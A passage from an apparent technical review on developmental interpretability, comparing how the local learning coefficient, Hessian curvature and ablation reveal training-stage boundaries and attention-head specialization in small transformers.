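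Large groups of weights shrank towards zero during LR3 and LR4. The final layer-normalization step multiplies each of the 64 entries of the model's internal vector by a learned factor, and the output weights then combine the results into a prediction. Many of these factors and output weights went to zero, so the prediction came to depend on only a few entries. In LR4 the shrinking spread to earlier normalization steps, most strongly to the one before the first attention layer. Training used no weight decay or dropout, the usual methods for pushing a network towards smaller or simpler solutions.

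These changes could lower the LLC without much effect on the loss. If a learned factor and its bias are both zero, the output weights that multiply them can take any value. Each weight freed lowers the LLC by 1/2 if its effect on the loss was previously quadratic, so a fall of 56.4 would correspond to about 113 such weights. This argument is exact only when the factors reach zero, but in the trained model they become very small.

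Some attention heads also came to attend to fixed positions whatever the input contained, such as the previous token or the previous y. Hoogland and colleagues measured how concentrated each head's attention was and how much it varied between inputs, and the stages in the concentration curves closely matched those of the LLC. A head that always ignores certain positions can make some of its weights irrelevant, which would also lower the LLC. This does not apply to a head that attends to the previous token, because it still uses every position at some point.

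Hoogland and colleagues do not claim to have shown that any of these changes caused the fall. They could not say how close to zero a weight must be to count as unused, or whether the shrinking weights account for the whole fall. The Bayesian learning theory they use also explains the fall only partly. A lower LLC at the same loss lowers the free energy, but an ideal Bayesian learner would have preferred the simpler solution from the start, so it should not pass through the more complex one first.

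In LR3 and LR4, the model's predictions continued to improve on typical sequences but got worse when the x vectors were much larger than usual. This decline hardly affects the average loss because such inputs are so rare in the training distribution. The LLC curve doesn't show every change either. Within LR2, it has no plateau at about step 23,000, when the benefit from the later examples in a sequence stopped growing while the benefit from the first few continued to grow.

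### Heads that divide a list of numbers

In the regression model, the heads' changes are only one of several possible reasons for the falling LLC. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) studies a simpler model with one layer, two attention heads and no feed-forward blocks. It reads ten different numbers between 0 and 50, then a separator, and has to output the numbers in ascending order.

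Each head has to attend to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one just written, and copy that number to the output. Urdshals and Urdshals multiplied each head's weights together to get a table showing which outputs become more likely when the head attends to each number. High values on the diagonal mean that the head copies those numbers. They also tracked the circuit rank, which is the sum of the ranks of these tables and of the matching tables for where the heads attend. It falls when the rows of the tables can be built from fewer independent patterns.

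The model passed through three stages. It learned to sort in roughly the first hundred steps, while its loss fell steeply and its LLC rose. Both curves then flattened while the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. In the last stage, the heads split the numbers between them, each copying its own contiguous blocks. The circuit rank dropped as this split began, and the LLC fell moderately before stabilizing.

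The split also appears in the loss, which fell during the last stage on lists like those in training but not on test lists whose numbers were closer together. Whether a whole-model loss curve shows a change in the heads can therefore depend on the data used to compute it.

In the earlier two-head example, (u + v − 1)², which is the simplest picture of shared work, passing work from one head to the other left the LLC unchanged. The sorting heads must therefore have done more than pass work between them for the LLC to fall, and their falling circuit rank suggests that their weights also became less intricate. Urdshals and Urdshals interpret the split as a simpler solution than two overlapping heads. The LLC fell even when they trained without weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the only reason. The evidence that specialization itself lowers the LLC is still only that the two happened at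 the same time.

*Attention Head Specialization* (2026) proposes that the sudden drops in loss as heads specialize during training reflect a phase transition that depends on the amount of data. In a solvable model of attention, heads specialize only above a critical amount of data. Experiments on BERT showed similar behavior, but a phase transition is strictly defined only in the limit of infinite size, so a finite network cannot establish one on its own. The proposal also concerns drops in the loss, whereas the formation of the language model's induction circuit showed most clearly in the LLC.

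### Curvature in the language model

Wang and colleagues computed the Hessian trace of the whole language model on the same text. The trace showed the boundaries between LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4, but did not distinguish LM2 from LM3. It kept rising after LM4, although the LLC had almost stopped.

The trace may not show the boundary at step 6,500 because it gives more weight to steeper directions. In this model, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the curvature in the steepest direction, reached about 5,000 during training. If three directions with a curvature of 10 each became flat, the LLC would fall by 1.5 but the trace by only 30, and an increase of less than one percent in the steepest direction's curvature could cancel that drop in the trace. The continued rise in LM5 could come from directions that grew steeper, which would raise the trace but not the LLC. No one has tested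 either explanation on the model itself.

A related measure, the trace of the Fisher information matrix, gave much the same curve with more noise. This matrix measures how sensitive the probability the model assigns to a text is to each weight, averaged over texts the model generates. It equals the Hessian the loss would have if those texts were the real data. Wang and colleagues therefore had to generate new texts at every checkpoint, which added random variation. They also used only 30 texts and 5 random vectors per estimate, instead of 100 and 50. Because the two traces rest on nearly the same calculation, their agreement is weak evidence that the boundaries are real.

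The rank of the Hessian should in theory be a better guide to the LLC. The rank is the number of directions in which the loss curves, and half of it is a lower bound on the LLC. If three directions became flat, the rank would fall by three even if their curvature had been slight. In practice, no eigenvalue of such a large matrix is exactly zero, so the researcher has to choose a threshold below which a direction counts as flat.

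Wang and colleagues estimated the Hessian's rank using two eigenvalue thresholds. With a fixed threshold of 500, the estimate barely changed early in training and changed only slightly later. With a threshold of 7 percent of the largest eigenvalue at each checkpoint, the estimate had no recognizable relation to the training stages. Both thresholds exclude directions of modest curvature, which would make the rank more informative than the trace. Wang and colleagues call the results inconclusive because the problem could be the estimate or the rank itself.

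### Curvature in the regression model

For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the Hessian trace and the largest eigenvalues on 1,024 sequences. They report that these statistics did not show three of the four LLC boundaries. Curvature and LLC rose together in the first part of LR2, but at about step 20,000 the curvature began to fall while the LLC was still rising. Both fell in the first part of LR3. The curvature began to rise again at about step 120,000, close to the start of LR4 at step 126,000, which is presumably the one boundary the statistics showed.

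The curvature thus began to rise just before the LLC's largest fall. Curvature can rise while the LLC falls if a few directions become steeper and others become flat. For example, if the loss near the minimum changes from w₁² + w₂² to 5w₁², the Hessian trace rises from 4 to 10 but the LLC falls from 1 to 1/2.

Set side by side, the signals disagree about most of the boundaries.

| Boundary | Step | Clear in the loss? | Plateau in the LLC? | Found in the curvature? |
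|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1–LM2 | 900 | no | yes | yes |
| LM2–LM3 | 6,500 | no | yes | no |
| LM3–LM4 | 8,500 | no | yes | yes |
| LM4–LM5 | 17,000 | no | yes | no, the trace continues to rise |
| LR1–LR2 | 1,000 | yes | yes | no |
| LR2–LR3 | 40,000 | yes | yes | no |
| LR3–LR4 | 126,000 | no | yes | probably, at about 120,000 |
| LR4–LR5 | 320,000 | no | yes | no |

A change inside a model can therefore appear in one whole-model signal and not in another. When the induction heads start to form at step 8,500, the LLC and the Hessian trace have a boundary, but the loss has no clear one. When in-context learning starts in the regression model at step 1,000, the loss and the LLC have a boundary, but the curvature does not.

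The table favors the LLC because its list of boundaries came from the LLC. It has no row for the curvature's turn at step 20,000 in the regression model, although that turn comes shortly before the model stopped gaining more from later examples. A list based on the curvature would include the turn as a boundary the LLC missed. Attention scores, ablations and tests of behavior provide a fairer comparison because they use neither signal. They support the LLC boundary at step 8,500 in the language model well, but provide much less evidence about the one at step 17,000, where the main change inside the model is still unknown.

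## Boundaries found by measuring one attention head at a time

The two-layer language model's LLC falls by only 1.57 during LM3. A few weights in one head could account for that, but so could large changes in many heads that nearly offset one another. Wang and colleagues measured each head's LLC separately and found that the LLCs of the 11 multigram heads (of 16 in total) begin to decline after LM2. When they retrained the model from other random starting points, this decline appeared every time, but in some of the runs the whole-model LLC did not fall.

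### One curve for each head

The main measurements are weight-refined LLCs on ordinary training text, with one curve for each of the sixteen heads in the original run. If the heads have the usual width for a model of this size, each contains about 33,000 weights, or 1 percent of the total.

Within each layer, the curves start out similar, then come to differ in height, shape and the steps at which they peak. The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, end at almost the same value, towards the low end of their layer. The heads that mainly close brackets also end low, while those that store many different phrases end higher.

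To test this pattern, Wang and colleagues estimated how many sequences each head had memorized. They ablated the head, took the 1,000 predictions that worsened most, and counted the distinct patterns among them. A bracket-closing head can account for hundreds of these predictions with a few bracket pairs, whereas a head that stores news phrases needs a separate entry for each phrase. The count correlates with the head's final LLC (r² = 0.78 in layer 0 and 0.81 in layer 1).

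These correlations are high, but they come from very few points. If the fits include only the multigram heads, layer 0 has five points and layer 1 has six, and chance alone would produce correlations this strong about 5 percent and 1.5 percent of the time, respectively. Still, the count comes from ablation and the LLC from perturbing weights, so their agreement supports interpreting a head's LLC as the amount of information its weights hold.

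### Grouping the curves by shape

Wang and colleagues also clustered the curves without using the type labels. Their main method, K-means, divides the curves into a chosen number of groups so that each curve lies as close as possible to the average of its group. In layer 0, K-means with three groups reproduces the three types exactly: the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4, the current-token head 0:5, and the five multigram heads. In layer 1, K-means with two groups separates the induction heads from the six multigram heads. A random assignment with the same group sizes would match the types 1 time in 168 for layer 0 and 1 time in 28 for layer 1.

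The match depends on the number of groups, which Wang and colleagues chose by eye. They also calculated three standard indices of how well the groups separate. For K-means in layer 0, one index is best with two groups, another with four and the third with five, so none is best with the three groups that match the types. Wang and colleagues consider the indices unreliable with only eight curves per layer.

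How the heads are grouped also depends on the method. Two of the four methods recover the three types in layer 0. The other two group the current-token head with the previous-token heads and split the multigram heads instead. In layer 1, three methods isolate the induction heads, and the fourth groups them with heads 1:3 and 1:5, which handle brackets and paired constructions such as "neither ... nor".

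The groups also depend on computer code, because Wang and colleagues joined each head's curve on the training text to its curve on code before grouping the heads. The induction heads have higher LLCs on code than on general text, so the code curves may partly explain why these heads separate from the others.

New training runs provide a stronger test because they were not used to choose the groups. Wang and colleagues trained three more models in the same way with different random seeds, then sorted the new models' heads using groups fitted to the original run. In layer 1, two groups contained all the induction heads and no other heads in all three new runs. Two of these runs have one induction head and the third has two, so random assignment with the same group sizes would have a 1 in 1,792 chance of doing this in all three. The single induction head is 1:0 in one run and 1:6 in another,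 so its number in the layer cannot explain the match.

The result for layer 0 is weaker. Three groups match the types exactly in only one of the new runs. In another, the current-token head is grouped with the multigram heads.

Heads of different types develop differently, most reliably in layer 1. But the grouping compares whole curves, so it does not locate boundaries. Two curves can be close overall even if they peak at different steps, and a difference in height can separate curves that change direction at the same step.

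### When the heads decline but the whole model does not

Of the four runs, the original and one of the new ones develop two previous-token heads and two induction heads, and the other two develop one of each. Every run has one current-token head. The remaining heads are multigram heads, with 11 in each of the first two runs and 13 in each of the other two.

Wang and colleagues report that some runs have no LM3, the stage in which the whole-model LLC declines. They do not say how many, but the original run has the stage, so at most three of the four runs lack it. In every run, however, the LLCs of the multigram heads begin to decline after LM2.

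The same kind of change in the same type of head can therefore appear in the whole-model LLC in one run but not in another, even when the architecture, training data and training procedure are the same. In the original run, a researcher with only the whole-model curve would place a boundary at step 6,500 and could then look for its cause. In a run without LM3, that curve would not show that most of the heads had started to decline.

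Wang and colleagues interpret a falling LLC as a decrease in the information in the weights. They compare the rise and fall of a head's LLC to brain development, in which the brain first forms a surplus of connections between neurons and later prunes them. They avoid the word "forgetting" because its meaning here is unclear and a head can lose information without the model's predictions getting worse.

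The timing of the decline is less exact than that of the whole-model stages. Hoogland and colleagues found those stages with a fixed procedure, but Wang and colleagues compared the peaks and plateaus of the heads' curves by inspection. "After LM2" is therefore only a rough time, and the heads may start to decline together or over several thousand steps.

In a run without LM3, the whole-model LLC never falls, but its rise could still pause between LM2 and LM4. Such a pause would be a weaker sign of the boundary than a decline, but the fixed procedure can still count it as a boundary.

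The two groups' results also conflict on how common such runs are. Hoogland and colleagues found LM3 in all five runs they compared, which had the same architecture. Differences in how the two groups estimated the LLC may explain part of this conflict. Wang and colleagues used 4 sampling chains per estimate instead of 20, which makes the random error of the average about 2.2 times as large, and they raised nβ from 23 to 30. With these settings, even the original run's LM3 decline flattened out on several kinds of text, including simple stories and computer code. On other texts it moved earlier, to between steps 5,500 and 8,000. Wang and colleagues think the change in settings is a more likely cause than the texts.

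The formula for a single weight with a pull towards the checkpoint shows roughly how much nβ could matter. If a weight adds a·w² to the loss and γ is 200, the estimated LLC drops when a falls to a fifth of its value. With nβ = 30 instead of 23, this drop is 19 percent smaller if a goes from 100 to 20, and 22 percent larger if a goes from 1 to 0.2. An adjustment of this size could erase a decline of 1.57 if that was the small remainder of much larger rises and falls, but it would not erase a large decline to which most weights contributed.

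The missing stage may therefore be partly an effect of measurement. Even so, the single-head curves are the more dependable signal of this change, because they showed the decline in every run and the whole-model curve did not. Four runs of one small architecture without feed-forward blocks show that such a mismatch can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens or whether it happens in other transformers.

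### What could hide the decline

Wang and colleagues do not explain why the whole-model LLC fails to fall in some runs. Of the four ways a local change can stay hidden, two are unlikely here. The change involves 11 or 13 of the 16 heads, so it is not confined to a small part of the model. Staggered timing alone cannot explain it either, because the total still declines, though more smoothly, when the heads decline one after another.

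A more plausible explanation is that a rise elsewhere offsets the decline. The induction circuit forms during LM3 and LM4, and the whole-model LLC rises by 8.62 in LM4 of the original run. In LM3 of that run, the rises and falls may nearly balance, leaving a net change of −1.57. If the induction circuit formed slightly earlier in another run, or the multigram heads declined more slowly, the rise would outweigh the decline and LM3 would disappear.

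The rise could come from weights outside the attention heads. The model has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and represents each position by a vector of 256 numbers, so the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions contain about 2.6 million weights, most of the model's total. The whole-model estimate lets these weights vary, while the single-head estimate holds them fixed.

Overlap between heads could also hide the decline, even if no part of the model has a rising LLC. In the earlier example of two overlapping heads, the loss is (u + v)². If u stops affecting the prediction, the loss becomes v². The LLC of u then falls from 1/2 to 0, but the LLCs of v and of the whole model remain at 1/2.

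Heads in the model take over roles from one another during training. Ablation at step 8,500 shows that head 0:0 helps predict "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago". By the end of training, head 1:0 has this role, although it had no apparent part in it at step 8,500. Head 1:1 similarly replaces head 0:7 in completing comparisons such as "more ... than". The pattern in the example could arise if two heads share a role for a time and then only one of them keeps it.

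The existing curves are not enough to distinguish an offsetting rise from overlapping work, because the LLCs of the heads do not add up to that of the model. It would help to measure the LLC of all the multigram heads together, with every other weight frozen, in a run without LM3. If this joint value stayed level, the multigram heads were probably sharing work. If it declined, the explanation would have to involve the rest of the model.

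### Curvature of single heads

The Hessian traces of individual heads give a partial check on the LLC curves of the original run. In layer 0, the traces and LLCs of the multigram heads peak and start to decline at roughly the same time, near the end of LM2 or LM3. The previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4 stay on a plateau until they compose most strongly with the induction heads. The current-token head 0:5 differs from the rest in the size of its trace, and its plateau ends at about the time its composition with later heads briefly spikes, near the end of LM4.

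The traces separate the head types less clearly in layer 1. Induction head 1:7 peaks later than the other heads, but the curve for the other induction head, 1:6, resembles that of a multigram head. The 1:6 curve has two peaks, and Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the later one is a real turning point, the end of a plateau that began at the earlier peak, or an artifact of an unstable measurement.

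Noise causes a similar problem for heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5, whose plateaus have no obvious peak to mark as a boundary. The end of the plateau could serve as the boundary for these three heads, but not for 1:6, where it is unclear what counts as a plateau. Across the heads, changes in the trace follow changes in the LLC during LM1, LM2 and LM5. The match is less reliable during LM3 and LM4, which include the start of the multigram heads' decline.

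The shared peak in layer 0 is also a local boundary that is not visible in the whole-model trace, which does not distinguish LM2 from LM3. The cause is easier to identify here because the traces of the parts add up exactly to the whole-model trace. Single heads have traces of roughly 100 to 1,000, while the whole-model trace reaches tens of thousands. A modest decline in five heads can therefore be too small to notice in the total, even if nothing offsets it.

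The trace and the estimated LLC are less independent than their definitions suggest, because the sampler is pulled towards the checkpoint. With Wang and colleagues' settings of γ = 200 and nβ = 30, a direction with curvature far above γ/nβ ≈ 6.7 contributes close to 1/2 to the estimate, as the theory requires. A direction with curvature far below 6.7 contributes about 0.075 times its curvature to the estimate and its full curvature to the trace.

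If a head had a trace of 500 made up entirely of very flat directions, its estimated LLC would be about 37. The heads' final LLC estimates lie between roughly 20 and 50, so this case is plausible. The LLC and the trace would then be two estimates of nearly the same quantity, and their agreement would add little evidence for a boundary. How far this applies to the real heads depends on how their curvature is distributed among directions.

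### Ablation over training

Ablation provides a more independent check because it uses neither a sampler nor second derivatives. Wang and colleagues tracked each head's ablation score throughout training, which is how much the loss rises when the head's output is replaced. They used three replacements: zero, the head's average output, and its output on another input (resampling).

These scores rise during LM4 for both previous-token heads and for the induction head 1:7. For the current-token head 0:5, they rise from late in LM2 to a peak in LM4 and then fall, most clearly with resampling. At the end of training, ranking the heads by resampling score gives almost the same order as ranking them by LLC, and ranking them by Hessian trace gives a similar order.

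| Head | LLC curve | Hessian trace | Ablation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:1 and 0:4, previous-token | form a group | noisy plateaus | rise in LM4 |
| 0:5, current-token | forms its own group | distinct in size, with a noisy plateau | peak in LM4, then fall |
| 0:0, multigram | like other layer 0 multigram heads, but higher | peaks with the other layer 0 multigram heads | distinct until LM5 |
| 1:6, induction | grouped with 1:7 | two peaks, resembles multigram heads | less distinct |
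| 1:7, induction | grouped with 1:6 | late peak | rise in LM4 |

The measurements differ most for head 0:0. For much of training, ablating it raises the loss far more than ablating any other multigram head in layer 0. Its scores also follow a different course from the others' and settle near them only in LM5. At step 8,500, the head spreads its attention over the single spaces in the preceding text, but it has largely stopped doing so by the end of training. Its LLC curve shows this early role less clearly, but correctly groups the head with the multigram heads it ends up resembling.

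Both measurements may be correct despite this disagreement, because ablation measures how much the model depends on a head's output, while the LLC measures how precisely the head's weights must be set. A head that does something simple can be important to the model and still tolerate many small changes to its weights. The LLC could therefore understate a change that makes a head more important without making its task more complex.

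For heads 0:5 and 1:6, the LLC separates the head types better than ablation does. This matters most for 1:6, whose Hessian trace is also ambiguous. Its ablation scores differ in shape from those of the multigram heads but rise less distinctly than those of 1:7. The evidence that 1:6 develops like an induction head therefore comes mainly from its LLC curve. On computer code, the LLC indicates that 1:6 forms several thousand steps later than 1:7.

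The type of ablation can also create a boundary. The scores for head 1:3 have a local peak at the boundary between LM2 and LM3 when zero replaces the head's output, but not with the other two replacements. Setting the output to zero also removes its average value, a constant that later parts of the model may depend on. Replacing the output with its average keeps that constant and produces no peak, so the peak probably reflects the model's dependence on the constant rather than a change in what the head carries from one token to another.

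The ablation scores change most clearly in the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, mostly during LM4. They do not independently date the decline that the multigram heads share after LM2. Outside the LLC, the best support for that decline is the peak in the layer 0 Hessian traces. That peak comes from the original run, where the whole-model LLC also falls. In runs where the whole-model LLC does not fall, the only evidence of a hidden boundary is the heads' LLC curves.

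## Boundaries found by changing the data on which heads are measured

A whole-model LLC can miss a boundary because it covers all the weights or because it averages over all kinds of text. To separate the two causes, Wang and colleagues first let all the weights vary and changed only the text. This revealed little new on most kinds of text, because the LLC curve kept its shape and only moved up or down.

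### The whole model on other kinds of text

The thirteen datasets were the Pile; encyclopedia articles; simple stories; abstracts of papers in mathematics, physics, computer science and economics; web text in English, French and Spanish; and code in Python, C and HTML. Among the abstracts, the LLC was highest for mathematics, followed by computer science, physics and economics.

| Text | Whole-model LLC curve | Decline during LM3 |
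|---|---|---|
| Pile, encyclopedia articles | close to the original | earlier, steps 5,500–8,000 |
| Scientific abstracts | close to the original, at a different height | earlier and especially pronounced |
| Simple stories, web text in three languages | close to the original, at a different height | flattens out |
| Code | different shape, with induction more prominent | flattens out |

This result favors the whole-model signal. Most of its boundaries stay in place on French web pages or physics abstracts, so they probably reflect changes in the model itself rather than peculiarities of the Pile.

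LM3 is less stable, shifting from steps 6,500–8,500 to 5,500–8,000. Wang and colleagues suspect that the increase in nβ from 23 to 30 caused this shift, rather than the texts. The stage also moved on the Pile, where the text was the same kind as before, which supports their explanation. A larger nβ changes the relative weight of steep and flat directions, so the rises and falls can balance at a different step for the same model.

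However, the setting cannot explain everything, because the decline flattened out on some texts and not on others even though all thirteen curves used the new value. That difference must come from the texts, their interaction with the setting, or noise. Wang and colleagues also describe the decline on scientific abstracts as reaching further into LM4 than before, which is hard to reconcile with an end at step 8,000.

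Flattening a decline can change the number of stages, because the fixed procedure places two boundaries around a true decline but only one at a pause. If changing a single setting can move a boundary by 1,000 steps, it makes little sense to compare that boundary with a head's curve to within a few hundred steps.

Code is the exception to the general pattern. It is so repetitive that the whole-model LLC shows the development of the induction heads more prominently on code than on ordinary text. But the LLC is still a single curve, so it does not separate the two heads.

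### Two induction heads that form at different times

The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, end training with almost the same LLC on ordinary text. When Wang and colleagues let only one head's weights vary and computed the loss on code, 1:6 ended with an LLC well above that of 1:7. Ablation suggests a matching difference in what the heads do. The predictions that worsen most without 1:6 tend to involve punctuation and special characters, while those that worsen most without 1:7 look more like ordinary prose.

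The code curve for 1:7 also peaks several thousand steps before the one for 1:6. To check whether these peaks are related to when the heads start to work, Wang and colleagues used the in-context learning score, which falls as the model gains more from earlier text. At each checkpoint they replaced the output of one induction head with its average and recomputed the score.

When head 1:7 is ablated, most of the remaining gain from earlier text should come from head 1:6, so the drop in the score shows when 1:6 develops. This drop coincides with 1:6's peak on code. When 1:6 is ablated instead, the drop coincides with 1:7's peak.

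Ablation is a cleaner test here than in many other cases because heads 1:6 and 1:7 are both in the last layer and work in parallel. Removing one leaves the other's attention and output unchanged, and no later head can compensate. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that later layers can make up for an ablated component and so hide its importance.

Wang and colleagues then let the weights of both heads vary together. On code, this joint LLC peaks when the ordinary score, with neither head ablated, stops falling. The match makes sense because both quantities depend on both heads, and the ordinary score can keep falling while either head is still improving. If the two heads' LLCs roughly added up, the joint LLC would peak between their separate peaks, at the step where the fall in one balanced the rise in the other. Since 1:6 has the higher LLC on code,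 the joint peak would tend to lie closer to 1:6's peak, which is the later of the two.

On ordinary text, the whole-model LLC shows all of this as a single stage, LM4, which lasts 8,500 steps. Someone with only that curve and the ordinary in-context learning score would conclude that the model learned induction once, gradually. They would miss that one head developed well before the other and that the two came to handle different kinds of repetition.

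Two events can easily look like one in the earlier model, which represents staggered changes as S-shaped drops. Two equal drops together have a single steepest point if their midpoints are closer than about 0.6 times the time each takes to go from 10 to 90 percent complete. If each head took 5,000 steps to go from 10 to 90 percent, the loss would still show one smooth fall when the second head developed up to 3,000 steps after the first.

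The delay was seen in a single training run, and Wang and colleagues matched the peaks and drops by eye. Two of their four runs have only one induction head, so such a delay cannot be a general feature of the architecture. The Hessian trace, a measure of curvature, does not help confirm the delay, because on code it was much noisier than on ordinary text and did not respond to most stage boundaries. Wang and colleagues call that result inconclusive, partly because some earlier runs with less computation had given less noisy values.

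### Using a one-layer model as the source of data

Code differs from ordinary text in many ways. To isolate the simple patterns in ordinary text, Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the data. Such a model cannot learn patterns that depend on combining heads in successive layers, so a head's LLC on this data should reflect how much its weights contribute to simpler predictions.

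Sampling text from the one-layer model would be the direct way to do this. To save computation, they compared the two models' full predictions instead:

loss(w; M) = average over positions of KL( M(context) ‖ f_w(context) )

Here M(context) is the one-layer model's probability distribution over the next token, and f_w(context) is that of the two-layer model with weights w. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

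Early in training, a head's LLC under this loss is similar to its LLC on ordinary text. Starting around LM3, every head's LLC under this loss falls relative to its LLC on ordinary text. The two-layer model's predictions also begin to differ from those of a one-layer model around this time.

During LM3, the LLCs of the layer 0 multigram heads begin to decrease under the one-layer loss, while those of the layer 1 heads increase. The LLCs of the layer 1 multigram heads start to decrease only in LM5, and much less steeply.

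Some of the largest relative decreases are easy to explain. The heads that become previous-token, current-token and induction heads still help to predict simple sequences at step 8,500, but have other roles by the end of training. Wang and colleagues were surprised by the decrease in the layer 0 multigram heads, because ablation shows that these heads mainly predict common sequences throughout training. They suggest that the heads stop predicting some simple sequences as they begin to support more complex predictions in layer 1.

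Part of the decrease could also come from the estimator. The definition of the data-refined LLC assumes that no nearby weights have a lower loss on the new data. Training minimizes the ordinary loss, so this may not hold for the one-layer loss, especially once the two-layer model predicts better than a one-layer model can. The sampler may then drift towards weights that bring the two models' predictions closer together. With nβ = 30, a drift that lowered the average loss by 0.1 nats would reduce the estimated LLC by 3, whereas the heads' final LLCs on ordinary text range from about 20 to 50.

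A drift that affected all heads alike could explain a general decline, but not a fall in layer 0 and a rise in layer 1. These opposite movements are therefore stronger evidence than the shared relative decrease that the heads changed.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* avoids this problem by using a loss that compares the perturbed model with the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes the checkpoint an exact minimum for any inputs. But that loss covers everything the checkpoint predicts on those inputs, and cannot isolate the part that a one-layer model could also predict.

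### The circuit for nested brackets

Wang and colleagues propose that the layer 0 and layer 1 multigram heads memorize simple sequences independently until about the end of LM3. After that, the layer 0 heads increasingly pass information to the layer 1 heads, which specialize in more complex sequences. They call this arrangement the multigram circuit and test it mainly on brackets.

The central head is 1:5. Of the predictions that depend on it most, 98 percent involve matching brackets, quotation marks or similar pairs, according to an automatic classification. The head attends mainly to the opening bracket. For head 0:7, which first helped with "Fitzgerald", the share at the end of training is 23 percent, although manual inspection adds more cases. Its attention is more spread out, which would fit a supporting role.

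To measure how much 1:5 depends on layer 0, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a form of ablation that changes only one route through the model:

1. They ran the model with the outputs of all the layer 0 multigram heads replaced by their averages, and saved the resulting output of head 1:5.
2. They ran the model again with everything intact, except that they inserted the saved output of head 1:5.
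3. They measured how much the loss on the closing bracket changed.

Because only the output of 1:5 differs in the second run, the other uses of the layer 0 heads do not affect the result.

The artificial test sentences contained either simple parentheses or a quotation inside parentheses, with a single token closing both. Ablating head 1:5 itself sharply raised the loss on both types. Path patching also raised the loss on the nested sentences, starting around when the LLC curves suggest that the layer 0 heads change roles. It raised the loss on the simple parentheses during LM4 too, but this effect was small by the end of LM5.

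The circuit therefore becomes specific to nesting over the course of training. During LM4, head 1:5 relies on layer 0 for both kinds of sentence, and only later mainly for the nested kind. In a nested sentence, the model must track an open parenthesis as well as an open quotation mark. A layer 0 head could, for example, record at the opening quotation mark that a parenthesis is already open, and 1:5 could then use that. Path patching shows that 1:5 depends on the layer 0 heads, but not what information they pass on.

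The test also covers only two levels and one combination of brackets, in artificial sentences. It is unclear how far such results carry over to natural text. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* ranked the heads and feed-forward blocks of the one-billion-weight model Pythia-1B by their LLCs and by the effects of ablating them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets, but only 0.16 on natural text with brackets.

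Composition scores, computed from the weights alone, provide a different kind of evidence. The type used here, K-composition, concerns which tokens the later head attends to:

K-composition = ‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / ( ‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖ )

The matrix W_QK determines where the later head attends, and the matrix W_OV determines what the earlier head writes. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

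The scores between layer 0 and layer 1 multigram heads fall during LM2 and start to rise in LM4, when the scores between layer 0 multigram heads and induction heads start to fall. For each layer 0 head, the scores with all six layer 1 multigram heads move almost in parallel, as one would expect if the layer 0 heads became a shared source of information for all six.

The scores between the multigram heads stay below 0.1. Two matrices with unrelated directions would score about 1/√256, or 0.06, in a model with 256 numbers per position, so the level of the scores is weak evidence that the heads are connected. The shared turn in LM4 is more informative. The path patching result avoids this problem because it measures an effect on predictions.

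Some sequences also move from layer 0 to layer 1. For example, "one year ago" moves from head 0:0 to head 1:0, though head 0:0 still predicts "ago" where it completes a word, as in "Santiago" or "archipelago".

Baker and colleagues later examined the same model with susceptibilities. A susceptibility measures how a slight shift in the data towards another kind of text affects a head's contribution to the loss under small changes to its weights. They describe it as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. They computed susceptibilities for single tokens, looked for patterns of variation shared by several heads, and found the induction circuit in all four training runs they examined.

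Baker and colleagues' evidence on brackets is weaker. One pattern involving closing brackets includes heads 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, which Wang and colleagues had linked to brackets by ablation. It also includes head 1:4, whose role in processing brackets is unclear. The pattern explains 0.73 percent of the variation in layer 0 and 0.11 percent in layer 1. Baker and colleagues also analyzed the layers separately, so the result supports the roles of the individual heads but not a connection between them.

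The whole-model LLC has a boundary at step 8,500, which researchers associate with the start of the induction heads. If the account of the multigram circuit is right, the multigram heads begin to reorganize at about the same time. A single boundary cannot show that two groups of heads are changing, or that one of them has nothing to do with induction.

### Whether the two layers cancel each other out

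During LM3, the LLCs of the two layers move in opposite directions, much like those of the two parts in the earlier change from u² + v⁴ to u⁴ + v², which offset each other exactly. Wang and colleagues measured the opposite movements in the language model, but they do not report that the rise in layer 1 equals the fall in layer 0, or that the LLC of the two groups together stays constant.

This movement also cannot directly explain why some runs have no LM3, because it appears under the one-layer loss, while LM3 is missing from the whole-model LLC on ordinary text. On ordinary text, the multigram heads of both layers begin to decline after LM2, so they do not offset one another.

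The sequences that change layers also do not prove cancellation, because a transfer such as that of "ago" can happen without either head's LLC changing, as in the example (u + v − 1)².

Even equal and opposite changes would cancel only if the heads' LLCs were roughly additive. Some evidence suggests that estimates can be nearly additive. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* reports that the joint LLC of the eight layer-0 heads in Pythia-1B is only 5.8 percent below the sum of their separate LLCs, although the heads' functions overlap. But that result comes from artificial bracket strings and a sampler that stays much closer to the checkpoint, so it may not apply to the two-layer model.

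Some of the measurements needed to test for cancellation already exist. Wang and colleagues computed the whole-model LLC under the one-layer loss and used this LLC to highlight the stage in which the model learns common sequences. In their three additional runs, they computed LLCs for each whole layer on ordinary text and on code. They did not examine in either case whether the changes in the layers cancel.

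A direct test would use the one-layer loss throughout and vary the weights of all the layer 0 multigram heads, then all the layer 1 multigram heads, then both groups together. If the first two curves moved in opposite directions during LM3 while the joint curve stayed level, that would confirm the cancellation directly. Repeating the test on ordinary text, with the remaining weights added to the joint measurement, would show whether a similar cancellation hides LM3 in the runs where it does not appear.

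## Splitting the loss by example, weight direction and component

The evidence for the hidden boundaries in the two-layer model comes mainly from LLC estimates, which depend on sampler settings. The loss can be computed without a sampler, and researchers have found ways to divide a change in it among individual weights, text examples or directions in weight space.

### Loss Change Allocation

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced Loss Change Allocation, which gives each weight a share of the change in loss at every training step:

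share of weight i at step t = ∂L/∂wᵢ · (wᵢ(t+1) − wᵢ(t))

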